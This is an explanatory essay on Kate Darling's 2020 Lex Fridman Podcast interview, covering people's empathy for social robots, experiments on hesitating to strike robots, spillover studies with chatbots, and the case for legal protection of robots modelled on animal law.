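# Lex Fridman's 2020 interview with Kate Darling on social robots and robot ethics

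## The 2020 conversation and the two people in it

*Kate Darling: Social Robotics* is a 73-minute interview about how people treat robots and how ethics and law should address it. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released it on 23 May 2020 as episode 98 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. His guest, Kate Darling, was then a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary technology laboratory. Much of the conversation is about her observation that people respond to robots as though they were alive, even when they know the robots are not.

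Fridman tells listeners at the start that he and Darling spoke before the outbreak of the pandemic, so they are not thinking of lockdowns when they discuss loneliness. He also mentions Andrew Yang as a current presidential candidate. The longest stretch of the interview, almost eleven minutes, deals with the mistreatment of robots. Fridman also asks about self-driving cars, falling in love with a machine, manipulation by companies, patents, and what Darling has learned about AI from raising a child.

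### The speakers

Darling came to robots from law. Her family moved from Rhode Island to Switzerland when she was nine, as InsideHook reported in a 2021 profile, and she earned a law degree from the University of Basel in 2008. Her doctorate, at ETH Zurich, was in intellectual property and the economics of law. She had not yet finished it when Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) introduced her to roboticists. By then she was the Media Lab's intellectual property specialist and had taught a class called "Robot Rights" at Harvard Law School with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Darling describes it to Fridman as a reading group from when she first became interested in the subject, and says she would teach it very differently now.

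Darling has since left MIT. In September 2023 The AI Institute (2023) announced that it had hired her to lead its research on ethics and society. She still runs that team at the organisation, which is now called the Robotics and AI Institute. Its executive director when she was hired was Marc Raibert, the founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Darling calls it the Boston Dynamics AI Institute in her own biography. Her employer develops robots, which is relevant when reading her later statements, though she held her main positions before she took the job.

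Fridman has been a research scientist at MIT since 2015. His university page lists studies of where drivers look, how hard they are concentrating and how they use driver-assistance systems, and he tells Darling that most of his current work is on autonomous vehicles. He started the podcast in 2018 and still introduced it in this episode as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. He calls the emotional connection between people and lifelike machines one of the most exciting topics in all of AI and would like to found a company that builds on it, so he is not a neutral interviewer on this subject.

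### Social robots, robot protection and robot rights

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through social cues such as movement, sound, gaze or speech. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) drafted a similar definition for lawmakers. The object must have a body and act with some autonomy, and its makers must have intended it for social interaction. She recognized that this could be too broad, and that it could also leave out machines people want to protect, such as military robots that soldiers grow fond of even though nobody designed them to be social. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, also falls outside her definition, yet it is one of the main examples in the 2020 interview.

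Anthropomorphism is the tendency to project human traits, feelings and intentions onto animals, objects and machines. Darling's examples are teddy bears and the faces people see in car headlights, and she thinks the tendency is especially strong with robots. Embodiment means having a physical body in the user's space, as a robot does and a chatbot does not. Darling uses this distinction when Fridman compares the abuse of robots with violent video games, replying that people react more viscerally to a thing in the room than to a figure on a screen. The distinction matters more today than in 2020 because companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants, have no bodies.

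Robot protection means legal limits on mistreating robots, modeled on animal cruelty law, and it need not assume that robots feel anything. Robot rights, by contrast, are rights that people would owe to a robot for its own sake, because of its capacities or experiences. In the interview, Fridman asks about robot rights. He sees no fundamental philosophical difference between a robot and a human being once their capabilities match, and he can imagine a civil rights movement for robots. Darling answers that she began from the same position but came to think the question could arise much sooner, while the machines are still "really dumb", because of how people perceive them.

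She says "robot rights" in that answer, as she did in the title of the Harvard class, but she means protection. Her 2012 writing is clearer. In the article, she bases the case for protecting robots on people's feelings and the values a society wants to maintain. In the abstract of the longer paper behind it, she mentions only limited legal protections "analogous to animal abuse laws". Evan Selinger, a philosopher who interviewed Darling about her work, wrote in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (2021) that most philosophical discussion of robot rights concerns whether robots could ever deserve rights that protect their own interests, while Darling was concerned with what abusing robots might do to people.

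### Why Darling objects to comparing robots with humans

Early in the interview, Darling tells Fridman that people commit a "fallacy" when they constantly compare robots to humans. She returns to the point when discussing jobs, romance with robots, and the book she was then writing on the history of animal domestication, later published as *The New Breed*. She also raises it when talking about her small son, who had learned so differently from the AI systems of the time that she no longer found the comparison interesting.

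Her objection is that artificial intelligence has strengths and weaknesses unlike those of people, and that engineers should aim to build something other than a copy of a person. On Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she gave the example of a screw falling on the floor of a car factory. A worker sees what has happened and picks it up, while a robot can't deal with it. She also cited Elon Musk, who tried to automate his Tesla factory fully, failed, and admitted on Twitter that he had underrated humans. When Fridman suggests in the interview that better engineering could close the gap between a pet and a husband, Darling allows that this might happen someday but asks why anyone would want it. She finds it "so boring" to recreate what people already have when they could make something different.

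The recommendation does not depend on the description. The description depends on what machines could do at a particular date, and that has changed a lot since 2020. The recommendation would hold even if a robot could do everything a person can, because a different kind of machine might still be more useful. It is a judgement about what to build, so someone who disputes it has to argue that it would be better to build copies of people.

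Some engineers argue that robots should at least have humanlike bodies, because they have to work in buildings with stairs, doorknobs and narrow passages. Darling called this reasoning "a total fallacy" in her conversation with Selinger. On Science Friday, she said that the world suits able-bodied humans of a certain height, and that ramps and wider passages would help people with wheelchairs and strollers while also letting in cheaper robots on wheels. This is attractive as public policy but less convincing as advice to manufacturers, who have to sell robots for the buildings that already exist. Darling herself has granted that the human form makes sense in some areas. The industry has not followed her, and humanoid robots are on the rise, according to *Social robotics expert Naomi Fitter on why humanoid robots are reaching a tipping point* (Simon, 2026). At a public lecture at Duke University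 in spring 2026, Darling again called the comparison with people "the wrong analogy", according to Duke Sanford, the university's school of public policy.

She also holds that the comparison itself does harm because it leads people straight to the fear of replacement. She writes in Behavioral Scientist's *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots* that the worry fades once she suggests thinking of a therapeutic robot as a kind of animal, because nobody supposes that an uncle who gets a dog will give up his human relationships. That is good evidence that the framing affects how people feel, but an analogy can't settle whether a nursing home will cut its staff after buying robots.

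### Jobs

Fridman asks Darling about Andrew Yang's campaign proposal for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone meant partly as insurance against automation. Darling had lived in Switzerland for twenty years and knew basic income as a left-wing idea with no special connection to robots, so she was intrigued that people in Silicon Valley had latched onto it. She thinks people overestimate the technology and then imagine each robot taking one person's job. She sees the same assumption in Bill Gates's suggestion to tax robots that replace workers, though she suspects reporters took him out of context. She prefers to think of robots as "a supplemental tool" that will change the job market without taking all the jobs in the next twenty years.

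Darling denies wholesale replacement, but she does not deny that many people will lose their work. She explained her reasoning more fully at about the same time in Kintopia's *AI Won't Take Over Our Jobs*, with two examples. Cash machines took over simple requests at banks, which freed tellers to handle a wider range of complicated ones. Patent offices were trying out AI to search for prior art (earlier work that may show an invention is not new), while human examiners still judged whether the material counted against the application. In both cases, the machine takes over some of the job's tasks and the worker spends more time on the rest.

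The argument depends on there being some work left that machines can't do. If a machine can also judge the relevance of the prior art, the examiner in the patent example keeps her job only if somebody decides to keep her. Darling partly concedes this, since she told Kintopia that employers and governments choose whether to help workers or replace them, and she recommended retraining and other measures to soften the damage. She also pointed out that the jobs AI creates may be in a different industry from the jobs it destroys. So in 2020 she had two reasons to doubt mass replacement: machines were not capable of it, and people could decide against it. The second reason is stronger because better machines do not refute it, but it is much less reassuring, since it shows that replacement is avoidable without showing that it is unlikely. At Duke in 2026, she described the matter as a political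 choice to invest in technology that helps people do their jobs better.

### The trolley problem, transparency and patents

Fridman's work on self-driving cars led them to the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Darling takes from it that there is no right answer, and that instinct can be a poor guide to rules that must apply to everyone. She values the data from the Moral Machine, a website by friends of hers that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should run over, but she would not base traffic rules on it. Someone who spares a doctor and hits a homeless person in one scene is not necessarily saying that cars should always hit homeless people. Fridman hopes that writing an algorithm for these choices will force people to discover what they think is right, but Darling thinks it is already showing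 that they disagree. She expects carmakers to avoid liability where they can and protect the driver, since nobody would buy a car that might sacrifice its owner.

Darling is cautious about the secrecy of recommendation algorithms, which she did not work on. She says companies need some competitive advantage, but people should be able to understand systems that make decisions about their lives. She is blunter about software patents, which are much closer to her training, and calls the system "just broken". Copyright covers code as soon as someone writes it down, but a rival can implement the same idea with slightly different code. A patent is expensive and can take five years, by which time the code is probably obsolete. She explains that the Media Lab made open source its default because new projects usually struggle to get anyone to use them, and theft is a much smaller concern.

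### The robots of 2020

Most of the machines Darling and Fridman discussed were simple. They included two iRobot products, the Roomba and the PackBot, which bomb disposal units used in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also included Pleo, a toy dinosaur of which Darling owned several, and a robotic baby seal for people with dementia. Both speakers admired the way Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, moved. Neither was impressed by the intelligence of Sophia, a talking humanoid that Darling called "kind of a puppet". Jibo and Anki, two makers of social robots for the home, had recently closed. Darling judged the voice interface of the voice assistant Alexa "still very primitive".

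With these in mind, she told Fridman that robots were "not even as smart as insects right now", and that she was therefore not worried about abuse for the robot's sake. She said this two and a half years before ChatGPT appeared. By the pair's second interview, in October 2022, the Lex Fridman Podcast listed Google's language model LaMDA among the topics. The comparison with insects is long out of date as a description of what AI can do. Her conclusion about abuse is harder to judge, because she reasoned from how clever a machine is to whether anyone can wrong it, and fluent conversation doesn't settle whether a system feels anything.

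## Why people feel for robots, and what mistreating one shows

According to Darling, people respond to a few cues from a robot, such as movement, a sound or a reaction to touch, and project the rest. On the 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast, she says the cues can be slight, as long as the robot does nothing that contradicts what the person has imagined. She calls this "expectation management", and it is why she thought a robot that only wriggled and made small noises could be more convincing than a voice assistant that tried to talk and got things wrong.

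### Pleo and the robot cat

Darling's main example is Pleo, a robot dinosaur about the size of a small cat that came out in 2007. It had touch sensors, an infrared camera and enough motors to move in a lifelike way. A tilt sensor detected when someone held it up by the tail, which made it squirm and cry out. *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021), an excerpt from her book, describes how she urged a friend to try this. As the cries grew louder, she told him to put the toy down, and they both petted it to make it feel better. Knowing exactly what its makers had programmed it to do did not stop her from feeling for it.

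Darling also owned a robot cat that cost about $100. She found it very hard to treat as alive because she kept expecting it to move like a real cat, and it never did. Hardly anyone expects a baby dinosaur or a baby seal to move in a particular way.

However, a robot that disappoints people does not always stop seeming alive. When Darling returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, she discussed Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered help in Microsoft Word. Clifford Nass, a researcher in human-computer interaction, thought people hated Clippy because they saw it as a social agent that interrupted them and forgot what they had told it. Darling and a student suspected the same of Marty, a supermarket robot that looks for spills. In the student's rough count of tweets, the biggest spike of hostile ones came when the shops threw Marty a birthday party with free cake. Darling's account does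 not predict whether a robot that falls short will stop seeming alive, like the cat, or go on seeming alive and become obnoxious.

Darling's advice to leave language out of social robots is now out of date. She gave it because language was the disappointing part, but by 2022 she said it no longer was. Nonphysical cues can be convincing too. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports that a humanlike identity and expressions of emotion made people more helpful towards chatbots, and that empathy accounted for part of the effect.

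People can feel for a robot even if it doesn't cry. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that people credited a robot with more capacity for pain when they had seen someone harm it. They found no evidence that the robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions made a difference. Pleo's whimpering may therefore have mattered less than Darling supposed, and the sight of someone dangling it by the tail may have mattered more.

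### The workshop

In 2012 an old schoolmate, Hannes Gassert, invited Darling to run a workshop at the next Lift conference in Geneva. As Darling tells it, about 30 people split into five groups, and each group got a Pleo to play with, name and dress up for a fashion show. After a coffee break, she and Gassert told the groups that the robots had misbehaved and needed a beating, then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet.

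Everyone refused. One participant took out her robot's batteries to spare it the pain. Another agreed to hammer a rival group's Pleo to save her own, but stopped mid-swing. A man took the hatchet to his own group's robot only when the organizers threatened to destroy all five.

Darling says this was not science. The participants were watching one another and had just spent 45 minutes making the robots into characters, and the toys were expensive. She wanted to find out whether empathy was behind the refusals, which led to the experiment described below.

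### Roombas and PackBots

Nobody designed the Roomba or the PackBot to be lovable, so people's attachment to them is useful evidence that people project onto robots with little encouragement. Darling tells Fridman that over 85% of Roombas have a name, and that owners who send one in for repair want the same one back. She gives no source for the percentage. *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) doesn't give a percentage either, but it says people often give human names to robots they are attached to, citing *My Roomba Is Rambo*, a 2007 study of Roomba owners by Sung and colleagues.

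Darling says that soldiers named their PackBot robots, held funerals for them with gun salutes, and were distressed when one broke. Her 2015 paper cites Julie Carpenter's 2013 dissertation on American bomb disposal personnel and their robots as evidence of this kind of attachment, but in the interview she gives no source for the funerals. She worries that a soldier might risk his life to save a machine whose purpose is to be blown up in his place.

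### The Hexbug experiment

For their experiment, Darling and colleagues recruited 101 people aged 18 to 57 through university mailing lists and asked each to hit a robot with a mallet. The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. Participants did not know beforehand what they would have to do. They watched the toy for a while, and then the experimenter handed them the mallet and told them to hit the toy.

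The experiment had a 3x2 design, with three story conditions and two movement conditions making six groups of 16 to 18 people. Each participant saw either a moving Hexbug or a still one. A third of the groups read nothing about it. Another third read that its name was Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favorite color was red. The rest read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The researchers timed how long each person hesitated, and gave anyone who refused a time one second longer than the longest they had measured.

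People hesitated longer after reading either story. Those who read about Frank waited 5.44 seconds on average, and those who read about the object's past waited 6.06 seconds, compared with 3.53 seconds for those who read nothing. Movement had no significant overall effect, with averages of 4.84 seconds for moving robots and 5.13 for still ones. When the researchers pooled the two stories, nearly all the difference between reading a story and reading nothing came from the robots that kept still.

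| Mean hesitation | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Still robot | 6.45 s | 2.58 s |
| Moving robot | 5.05 s | 4.44 s |

The gap was significant for still robots, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but not for moving ones. The researchers offered two explanations. The scuttling may have charmed some participants but put off those who disliked cockroaches. Or the toy's simple movements may not have lived up to the story, much as the robot cat disappointed Darling.

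They also gave participants a standard questionnaire on trait empathy, a person's stable tendency to feel with or for others. Of the three parts they used, only empathic concern, which measures compassion for others, made a significant difference to how long people hesitated. People who scored above the median hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and those below it for 3.55. This is the most valuable result in the paper because it counts against another explanation, that people might hesitate to smash a robot because it looks expensive. It is hard to see why compassionate people would worry more about the price. One participant wrote of feeling sympathy for the robot because they had both been at the lab for only a few months.

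In the book excerpt, Darling writes that compassionate people hesitated "especially when we personified the Hexbug with a name". The paper does not support singling out the name. Hesitation did not differ significantly between the two stories, and was slightly longer on average with the one that gave no name.

The result for movement seems to conflict with what she told Fridman in 2022, that people are "probably biologically hardwired" to respond to things moving on their own in their physical space, perhaps because their ancestors had to watch for predators. Both can be true if movement makes people see an agent without making them like it, just as people recognize a cockroach as alive and hit it anyway. But then movement alone can't explain sympathy, and in this experiment a paragraph of text had more effect than movement did.

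A later study found that a sad story about a robot made people keep helping it for longer, but did not make them report more empathy. *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić, 2022) describes an online experiment in which 220 people saw pictures of a robot that kept failing at its shopping and asking for help, with either a sad or a neutral version of its troubles. Either people are poor judges of their own motives, as Darling believes, or helping a robot is weaker evidence of empathy than it seems.

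In 2013, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues instead showed people videos of someone tormenting a Pleo, measured their physical arousal and asked how they felt. The violent video produced more arousal and more negative feeling than an ordinary one. Reactions were stronger in people with more trait empathy, and the relevant part of empathy in this study was fantasy, the tendency to identify with fictional characters. Darling and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a robot on a screen as they would to a film character, but feel ordinary concern for one in front of them. That would fit Darling's view of embodiment, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

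### Does cruelty to a robot reveal character?

Fridman tells Darling that robot abuse bothers him because it "reveals the evil in human beings", which he believes most people have. Darling doubts that there is absolute good or evil, and says only that behavior towards robots may reveal something about a person's "tendencies for empathy generally".

The Hexbug results support her version, within narrow limits. Among people who faced a still robot with a story, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was 0.37, so concern accounted for about a seventh of the variation in how people ranked on hesitation. Without a story, the correlation was slightly negative, so readiness to hit a nameless, motionless toy was not a sign of low compassion. Even where concern and hesitation are linked, a low concern score means only that someone feels less for others, not that they are evil.

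What mistreating a robot shows also depends on the motive. Boston Dynamics upset many viewers with a 2015 video of its engineers kicking the robot Spot, but the engineers were showing that it could keep its balance. The man with the hatchet in Geneva destroyed one Pleo to save four. Fridman said in 2022 that he had programmed Roombas to scream when he kicked them.

People who see someone mistreat a robot sometimes draw conclusions about that person's character. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating robots that varied in how human they looked. Whether participants gave a robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was, and the less progressive participants tended to reason about the abuser's character. This is evidence about how people judge such acts, and their judgments may well be wrong.

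### Does it make people crueler?

Even if callous people treat robots worse, mistreating robots may not make anyone callous. That would require spillover, meaning that how someone treats robots changes how they treat people or animals. Darling makes the same distinction about animal cruelty. Many American states require vets and social workers to report animal abuse because it often occurs alongside child abuse, but she notes that animal abuse could be just an indicator rather than a cause, and that research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed.

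Darling leaves three possibilities open. Abusing robots might train people's "cruelty muscles", a phrase she credits to Charlie Brooker, creator of the television series *Black Mirror*. It might instead be a harmless outlet, so that someone who screams at a robot no longer needs to scream at a person. Or people might keep how they treat robots separate from how they treat people, as she thinks most adults separate violent video games from real life. She calls the research on games inconclusive and suspects that restrictions for children are based more on caution than on evidence. She would ask the question again for robots because they have bodies.

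That last step is open to doubt. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that parents felt more sympathy for a device when they saw it treated aggressively, but in those cases their sympathy did not differ significantly between a robot and a tablet.

Darling said in 2020 that there was no evidence yet on spillover from robots. There is some now, mostly from studies of bots and chatbots. The largest, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), reports two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They believed their partner was either a bot or a human, though it was always a simple program. Then they played ten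 rounds with a real person.

Those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the person. Their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other group in the first experiment and about a quarter lower in the second. In the first experiment, they were also more likely to suspect that the next partner was not real, which could explain the result, but this difference in suspicion disappeared in the second. Lower empathy towards the bot explained part of the effect. Playing a program that always betrayed them also made people less cooperative with the next partner, while playing one that returned cooperation made them more cooperative.

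This counts against the idea that people keep machines and humans entirely separate. It is weaker evidence about cruelty, because the researchers varied what the partner was and how it behaved, while the worry about robot abuse is about what people do to a machine that can't retaliate.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, come closer. They told participants to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. Afterwards the participants wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a safety test. Raters scored the emails for hostility on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.08 for people who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.21 for those who had praised it. If scolding a machine were a good outlet for anger, one would expect the blame group's emails to be less hostile. But the researchers report no difference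 between the blame group and the neutral group, so the gap may be due as much to praise reducing hostility as to blame increasing it. The participants were also following instructions, and had no anger of their own to get rid of.

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and similar experiments. In one, by Tey and colleagues, 1,261 people worked with the same language model, labelled either "AI" or with a human name. Those who thought it was an AI were more demanding and afterwards judged a stranger's work more harshly, though the effect was small. Gu and colleagues conclude that short-term spillover is real, but nobody yet knows how long it lasts or how much it matters outside the laboratory.

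In a longer trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot made no significant overall difference to people's social health or relationships, but those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends. If that holds for robots, spillover is most likely with the most lifelike ones.

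### Politeness and the practice of empathy

Fridman is always polite to machines and likes the idea of teaching children to say please to Alexa as a way to practice empathy. Darling agrees, but then plays devil's advocate and argues for letting people use machines as an outlet for bad behavior. Some parents had already complained that voice assistants taught children to bark commands, and Google and Amazon responded with optional features that encourage children to say please.

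Adults have less reason to be polite to an AI. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness to an AI declined over a session. Rudeness may even seem to get better answers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, researchers at Penn State got 84.8% correct answers from GPT-4o with very rude prompts, four percentage points more than with very polite ones. But Bernays and colleagues, using the same model for a writing task, got better results from praise than from a neutral tone. Both results come from a model that is now well out of date, and neither shows how a habit of rudeness affects the user.

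Darling says that empathy is not "a zero sum game" and that people can train it like a muscle. She is answering critics who ask why anyone should practice empathy on robots when people and animals can actually suffer. In the book excerpt she concedes that time and energy are limited and that compassion fatigue is real, but points out that parents love a second child as much as the first. She also cites a 2019 study by Park and Valentino, who found that Americans who favored government health assistance were over 80% more likely to support animal rights.

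That study shows that concern for one group often goes with concern for another, but not that exercising the first increases the second. Darling's muscle metaphor also implies more than she can prove. If kindness to robots can change how people treat each other, cruelty to robots presumably can too. But if people keep robots and humans apart in their minds, neither saying please to Alexa nor kicking a Roomba would affect how they treat other people.

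An experiment by Kim and McGill, described by Guingrich and Graziano, is more awkward for Darling's reply. People watched a robot either dance, which made it seem humanlike, or move objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. Gu and colleagues explain the result as assimilation, in which people seem less human when machines seem more so. This explanation doesn't require a limited supply of empathy, so Darling could still claim that empathy is not zero-sum, but warmth towards the robot would still harm people.

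Researchers have only begun to try using robots to train empathy directly. For *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed robots in people's homes for two weeks. Each robot listened to a user's story and answered with similar stories that real people had written, presenting them either as other people's or as the robot's own. In interviews, users said that hearing other people's stories helped them connect with those experiences. All 40 people who finished the study had a robot, so the results can't show that the robots did more than the same stories on paper would have done.

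None of this work settles the question Darling raised in 2020. These researchers did not have people mistreat a physical robot over weeks or months and then measure how they treated other people or animals. Until someone runs such a study, using spillover to justify a law against robot abuse is guesswork.

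## The comparison with animals and the case for protecting robots

Darling had another reason to expect laws against robot abuse, one that does not depend on spillover. People protect some animals and eat others, and she thinks their attachments explain the difference better than biology does. In 2020 she told Fridman on the Lex Fridman Podcast that how people have treated animals is "a really helpful predictor" of how they will treat robots. She built *The New Breed* (2021) around this animal analogy and applied it to work, accidents, companionship and legal protection, though it suits some of these much better than others.

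### Tools, workers and family members

Darling predicts that people will divide robots as they have divided animals, forming strong bonds with some and treating the rest as equipment. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay for the British animal welfare charity RSPCA, she writes that people have long used some animals as tools and products and kept others as companions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, she added that this division differs between cultures, since some people eat dogs and others are appalled by the idea.

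This prediction is probably right, but it is imprecise. People also name boats and cars, so a machine doesn't have to resemble an animal to become a favorite. Darling also gives no rule for predicting which robots people will treat as family. The most useful part of the comparison is her account of dogs, which she thinks evolved to appeal to people before people began breeding them to be even more appealing. Robot makers can design that appeal on purpose, and much faster.

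Her examples of working animals are oxen that plowed fields, ferrets that pulled electrical wire through pipes, pigeons that carried mail and took aerial photographs, and navy dolphins that look for mines. She told Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling* that a horse-drawn carriage was in some ways the first semi-autonomous vehicle. People domesticated these animals to do things people could not, and she wants engineers to think of robots the same way.

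The examples show that a helper can be very useful without resembling a person, but not that companies will build such helpers. Farmers couldn't breed an ox to keep accounts, but engineers can choose to design machines specifically for the tasks people do now. Darling admitted in 2022 that the analogy was "not a perfect one" and that talking machines made it trickier.

### The ox and the tiger

The analogy is more useful in practice when a robot hurts someone. Darling told Selinger that holding a runaway robot responsible would be as absurd as blaming a tiger that a zookeeper had negligently let out of its cage. She added that ancient clay tablets contain rules for an ox that wanders into the street and does damage. The Code of Hammurabi, from Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, has one such rule. If an ox gored someone to death in the street, its owner owed nothing unless officials had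 warned him that it gored and he had failed to restrain it.

Traditional common law, however, treats the ox and the tiger differently. A tiger's keeper must pay for an injury even if he took every care, because everybody knows tigers are dangerous. The owner of a domestic animal pays only if he was careless or knew that particular animal was dangerous. The comparison rules out blaming the machine, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether a delivery robot is more like a tiger or an ox.

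A robot also differs from an ox in having a manufacturer. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, agree that somebody should pay for the harm a robot does, but they would apply the law on manufactured products, because people design every part of a robot, whereas an owner only trains an animal. The philosopher John Danaher disputes this contrast in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), pointing out that large teams build robots out of existing parts and that some of the software is opaque even to its makers. He thinks the animal comparison is still a good answer to the claim that a robot's autonomy frees its owner from responsibility. That seems right, but Johnson and Verdicchio offer the better guide to who should pay, because a company can keep changing how its robot behaves after selling it.

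### The argument of the 2012 paper

Darling presented her paper on protecting social robots at the We Robot conference in Miami in 2012 and published it in the book *Robot Law* in 2016. The original title spoke of legal "rights", according to *Silicon Rights* (2012), a law blog that reprinted the abstract, and she later changed the word to "protection". Her argument has four steps:

1. People perceive social robots as something like living things, even when they know better.
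2. Mistreating such a robot therefore offends people who see it, and it may harden the person who does it.
3. The law already protects animals according to how people feel about them, more than according to what the animals themselves can feel.
4. A society could therefore justify giving social robots limited protection, even if the robots feel nothing.

The evidence for the first step is good, and Darling gave striking examples. The American military tested a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the exercise because he could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg, and he called the test inhumane. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, told researchers that they put it out of the room while they changed clothes.

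The second step claims that mistreating robots offends people and that it hardens them. The first claim is easy to show. When videos of people "torturing" Pleos appeared online, some viewers were amused and others accused the video makers of horrible cruelty. The second is an empirical claim that nobody has proved. Darling took it from Immanuel Kant, who argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. She also gave the example of parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet, partly because it is expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat.

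Without the claim about hardening, the argument rests on offense, which is a weak reason for a law because plenty of legal behavior upsets people. Darling acknowledged that someone could accept her account of animal law and still object to basing laws on sentiment. She also listed the drawbacks: lawmakers would have to define mistreatment, owners would lose some control over their property, and companies might invest less in research.

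Her conclusion was cautious too. In the original abstract, she called her analysis "descriptive" and offered it as a basis for discussing what the law ought to be. She wrote, in the sentence Robohub picked out, that society "may well also want to protect social robots regardless of their capacities". This is a forecast of what people will want, so anyone who reads it as a proposal has to supply the reasons for protecting robots.

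### Whales, horses and dogs

Darling tells Fridman that nobody cared about whales until someone recorded them singing, and that the recording started the Save the Whales movement of the 1970s. She was more careful in her 2012 article, where she wrote that early campaigns existed but interested very few people. The biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale* in 1970, and campaigners used it effectively, so she is right about the popular movement. But humpbacks were first protected before the public had heard them. The International Whaling Commission had banned commercial hunting of humpbacks by 1966, because counts showed that whalers had killed so many that the species was in danger.

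Many Americans eat beef but strongly oppose killing horses for meat, though no biological difference between horses and cows justifies the distinction.

When Fridman remarks that he could take a shotgun to a Roomba without anyone calling it murder, Darling answers that people may also shoot their own dogs, though they may not torture them or set them on fire, at least in most states and countries. She is right that a dog is legally property and that torturing one is a crime, but whether an owner may shoot it depends on the place. In England, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes an exception for killing an animal in an appropriate and humane manner. New York's cruelty statute forbids killing an animal without justification, even one's own, and German law punishes anyone who kills a vertebrate without reasonable cause.

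Darling calls lines like the one between shooting a dog and torturing it arbitrary, but this one has a basis in suffering, because torture always causes pain and a clean shot may not. Attachment may explain why the law favors dogs over chickens, but suffering explains much of what the law forbids people to do to a dog. This is a problem for the third step of her argument, because people could become attached to a robot and a cruelty law would still have no suffering to prevent.

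### How Darling's position changed

In 2013 Darling gave a talk at Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet and society. According to Zuckerman's *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, she told the audience about a woman who had said she would have no problem torturing a robot and had asked whether that made her a bad person. Darling answered that it did.

By 2021 Darling was much less sure of the moral argument. When Selinger asked about her early position, she agreed that whether robot abuse makes people crueler is an unanswered empirical question. She had also been reading about nineteenth-century campaigners who could not persuade the public to protect animals for their own sake, so they argued that people who were cruel to animals would be cruel to people too. She said the campaigners "didn't have a shred of evidence" and that the argument caught on partly because the better-off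 were ready to believe that the lower classes beat their animals.

This was the argument she had borrowed from Kant. She now used it to predict that people would feel uncomfortable about violence toward some lifelike robots and would pass laws against it, whether or not the violence did any harm. She told Selinger that she was "not saying it's the best path". The change is smaller than it looks, since she had never firmly recommended a law, and in 2012 she had called the question "by no means simple". But she no longer offered the claim that such violence hardens people's character as a reason for a law, and instead treated it as something people say when they want one.

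Animals suffer, and that can justify a law against cruelty even if the nineteenth-century campaigners were wrong about how cruelty affects people. A law against robot abuse lacks that justification. If a legislature banned robot abuse to prevent violence against people, and research later showed no such effect, the only reason left for the ban would be that the abuse offends onlookers.

In her RSPCA essay, Darling reverses the analogy to argue for animals. A robot, she writes, suffers "no differently from a kitchen blender", yet people will prefer a robot dinosaur to a living slug. She hopes that noticing this preference will embarrass them into treating animals better, not into caring less about the dinosaur. This is her most persuasive use of the comparison because it requires no assumption about what robots can feel or what effect cruelty to them has.

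### Fridman's route to robot rights

Fridman's case for robot rights depended on robots matching human capabilities, and he wondered whether the right not to be killed would come first. Darling used to hold the same view because she thought people could probably recreate consciousness once they understood it. She still found the question worth discussing, but called it "kind of a far future question".

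Fridman's argument has a gap, because the capabilities he mentions are language and reasoning, and a machine might have both without experiencing anything. Someone who believes, as Kant did, that reason is the basis of moral status could still accept the argument, but most people who worry about animals could not. Darling raised this problem in 2022, when she and Fridman discussed a Google engineer who believed that the language model LaMDA was sentient. The writer Janelle Shane had interviewed another model, GPT-3, about what it was like to be a squirrel, and its answers were convincing. Darling concluded that a machine can describe an experience without having it.

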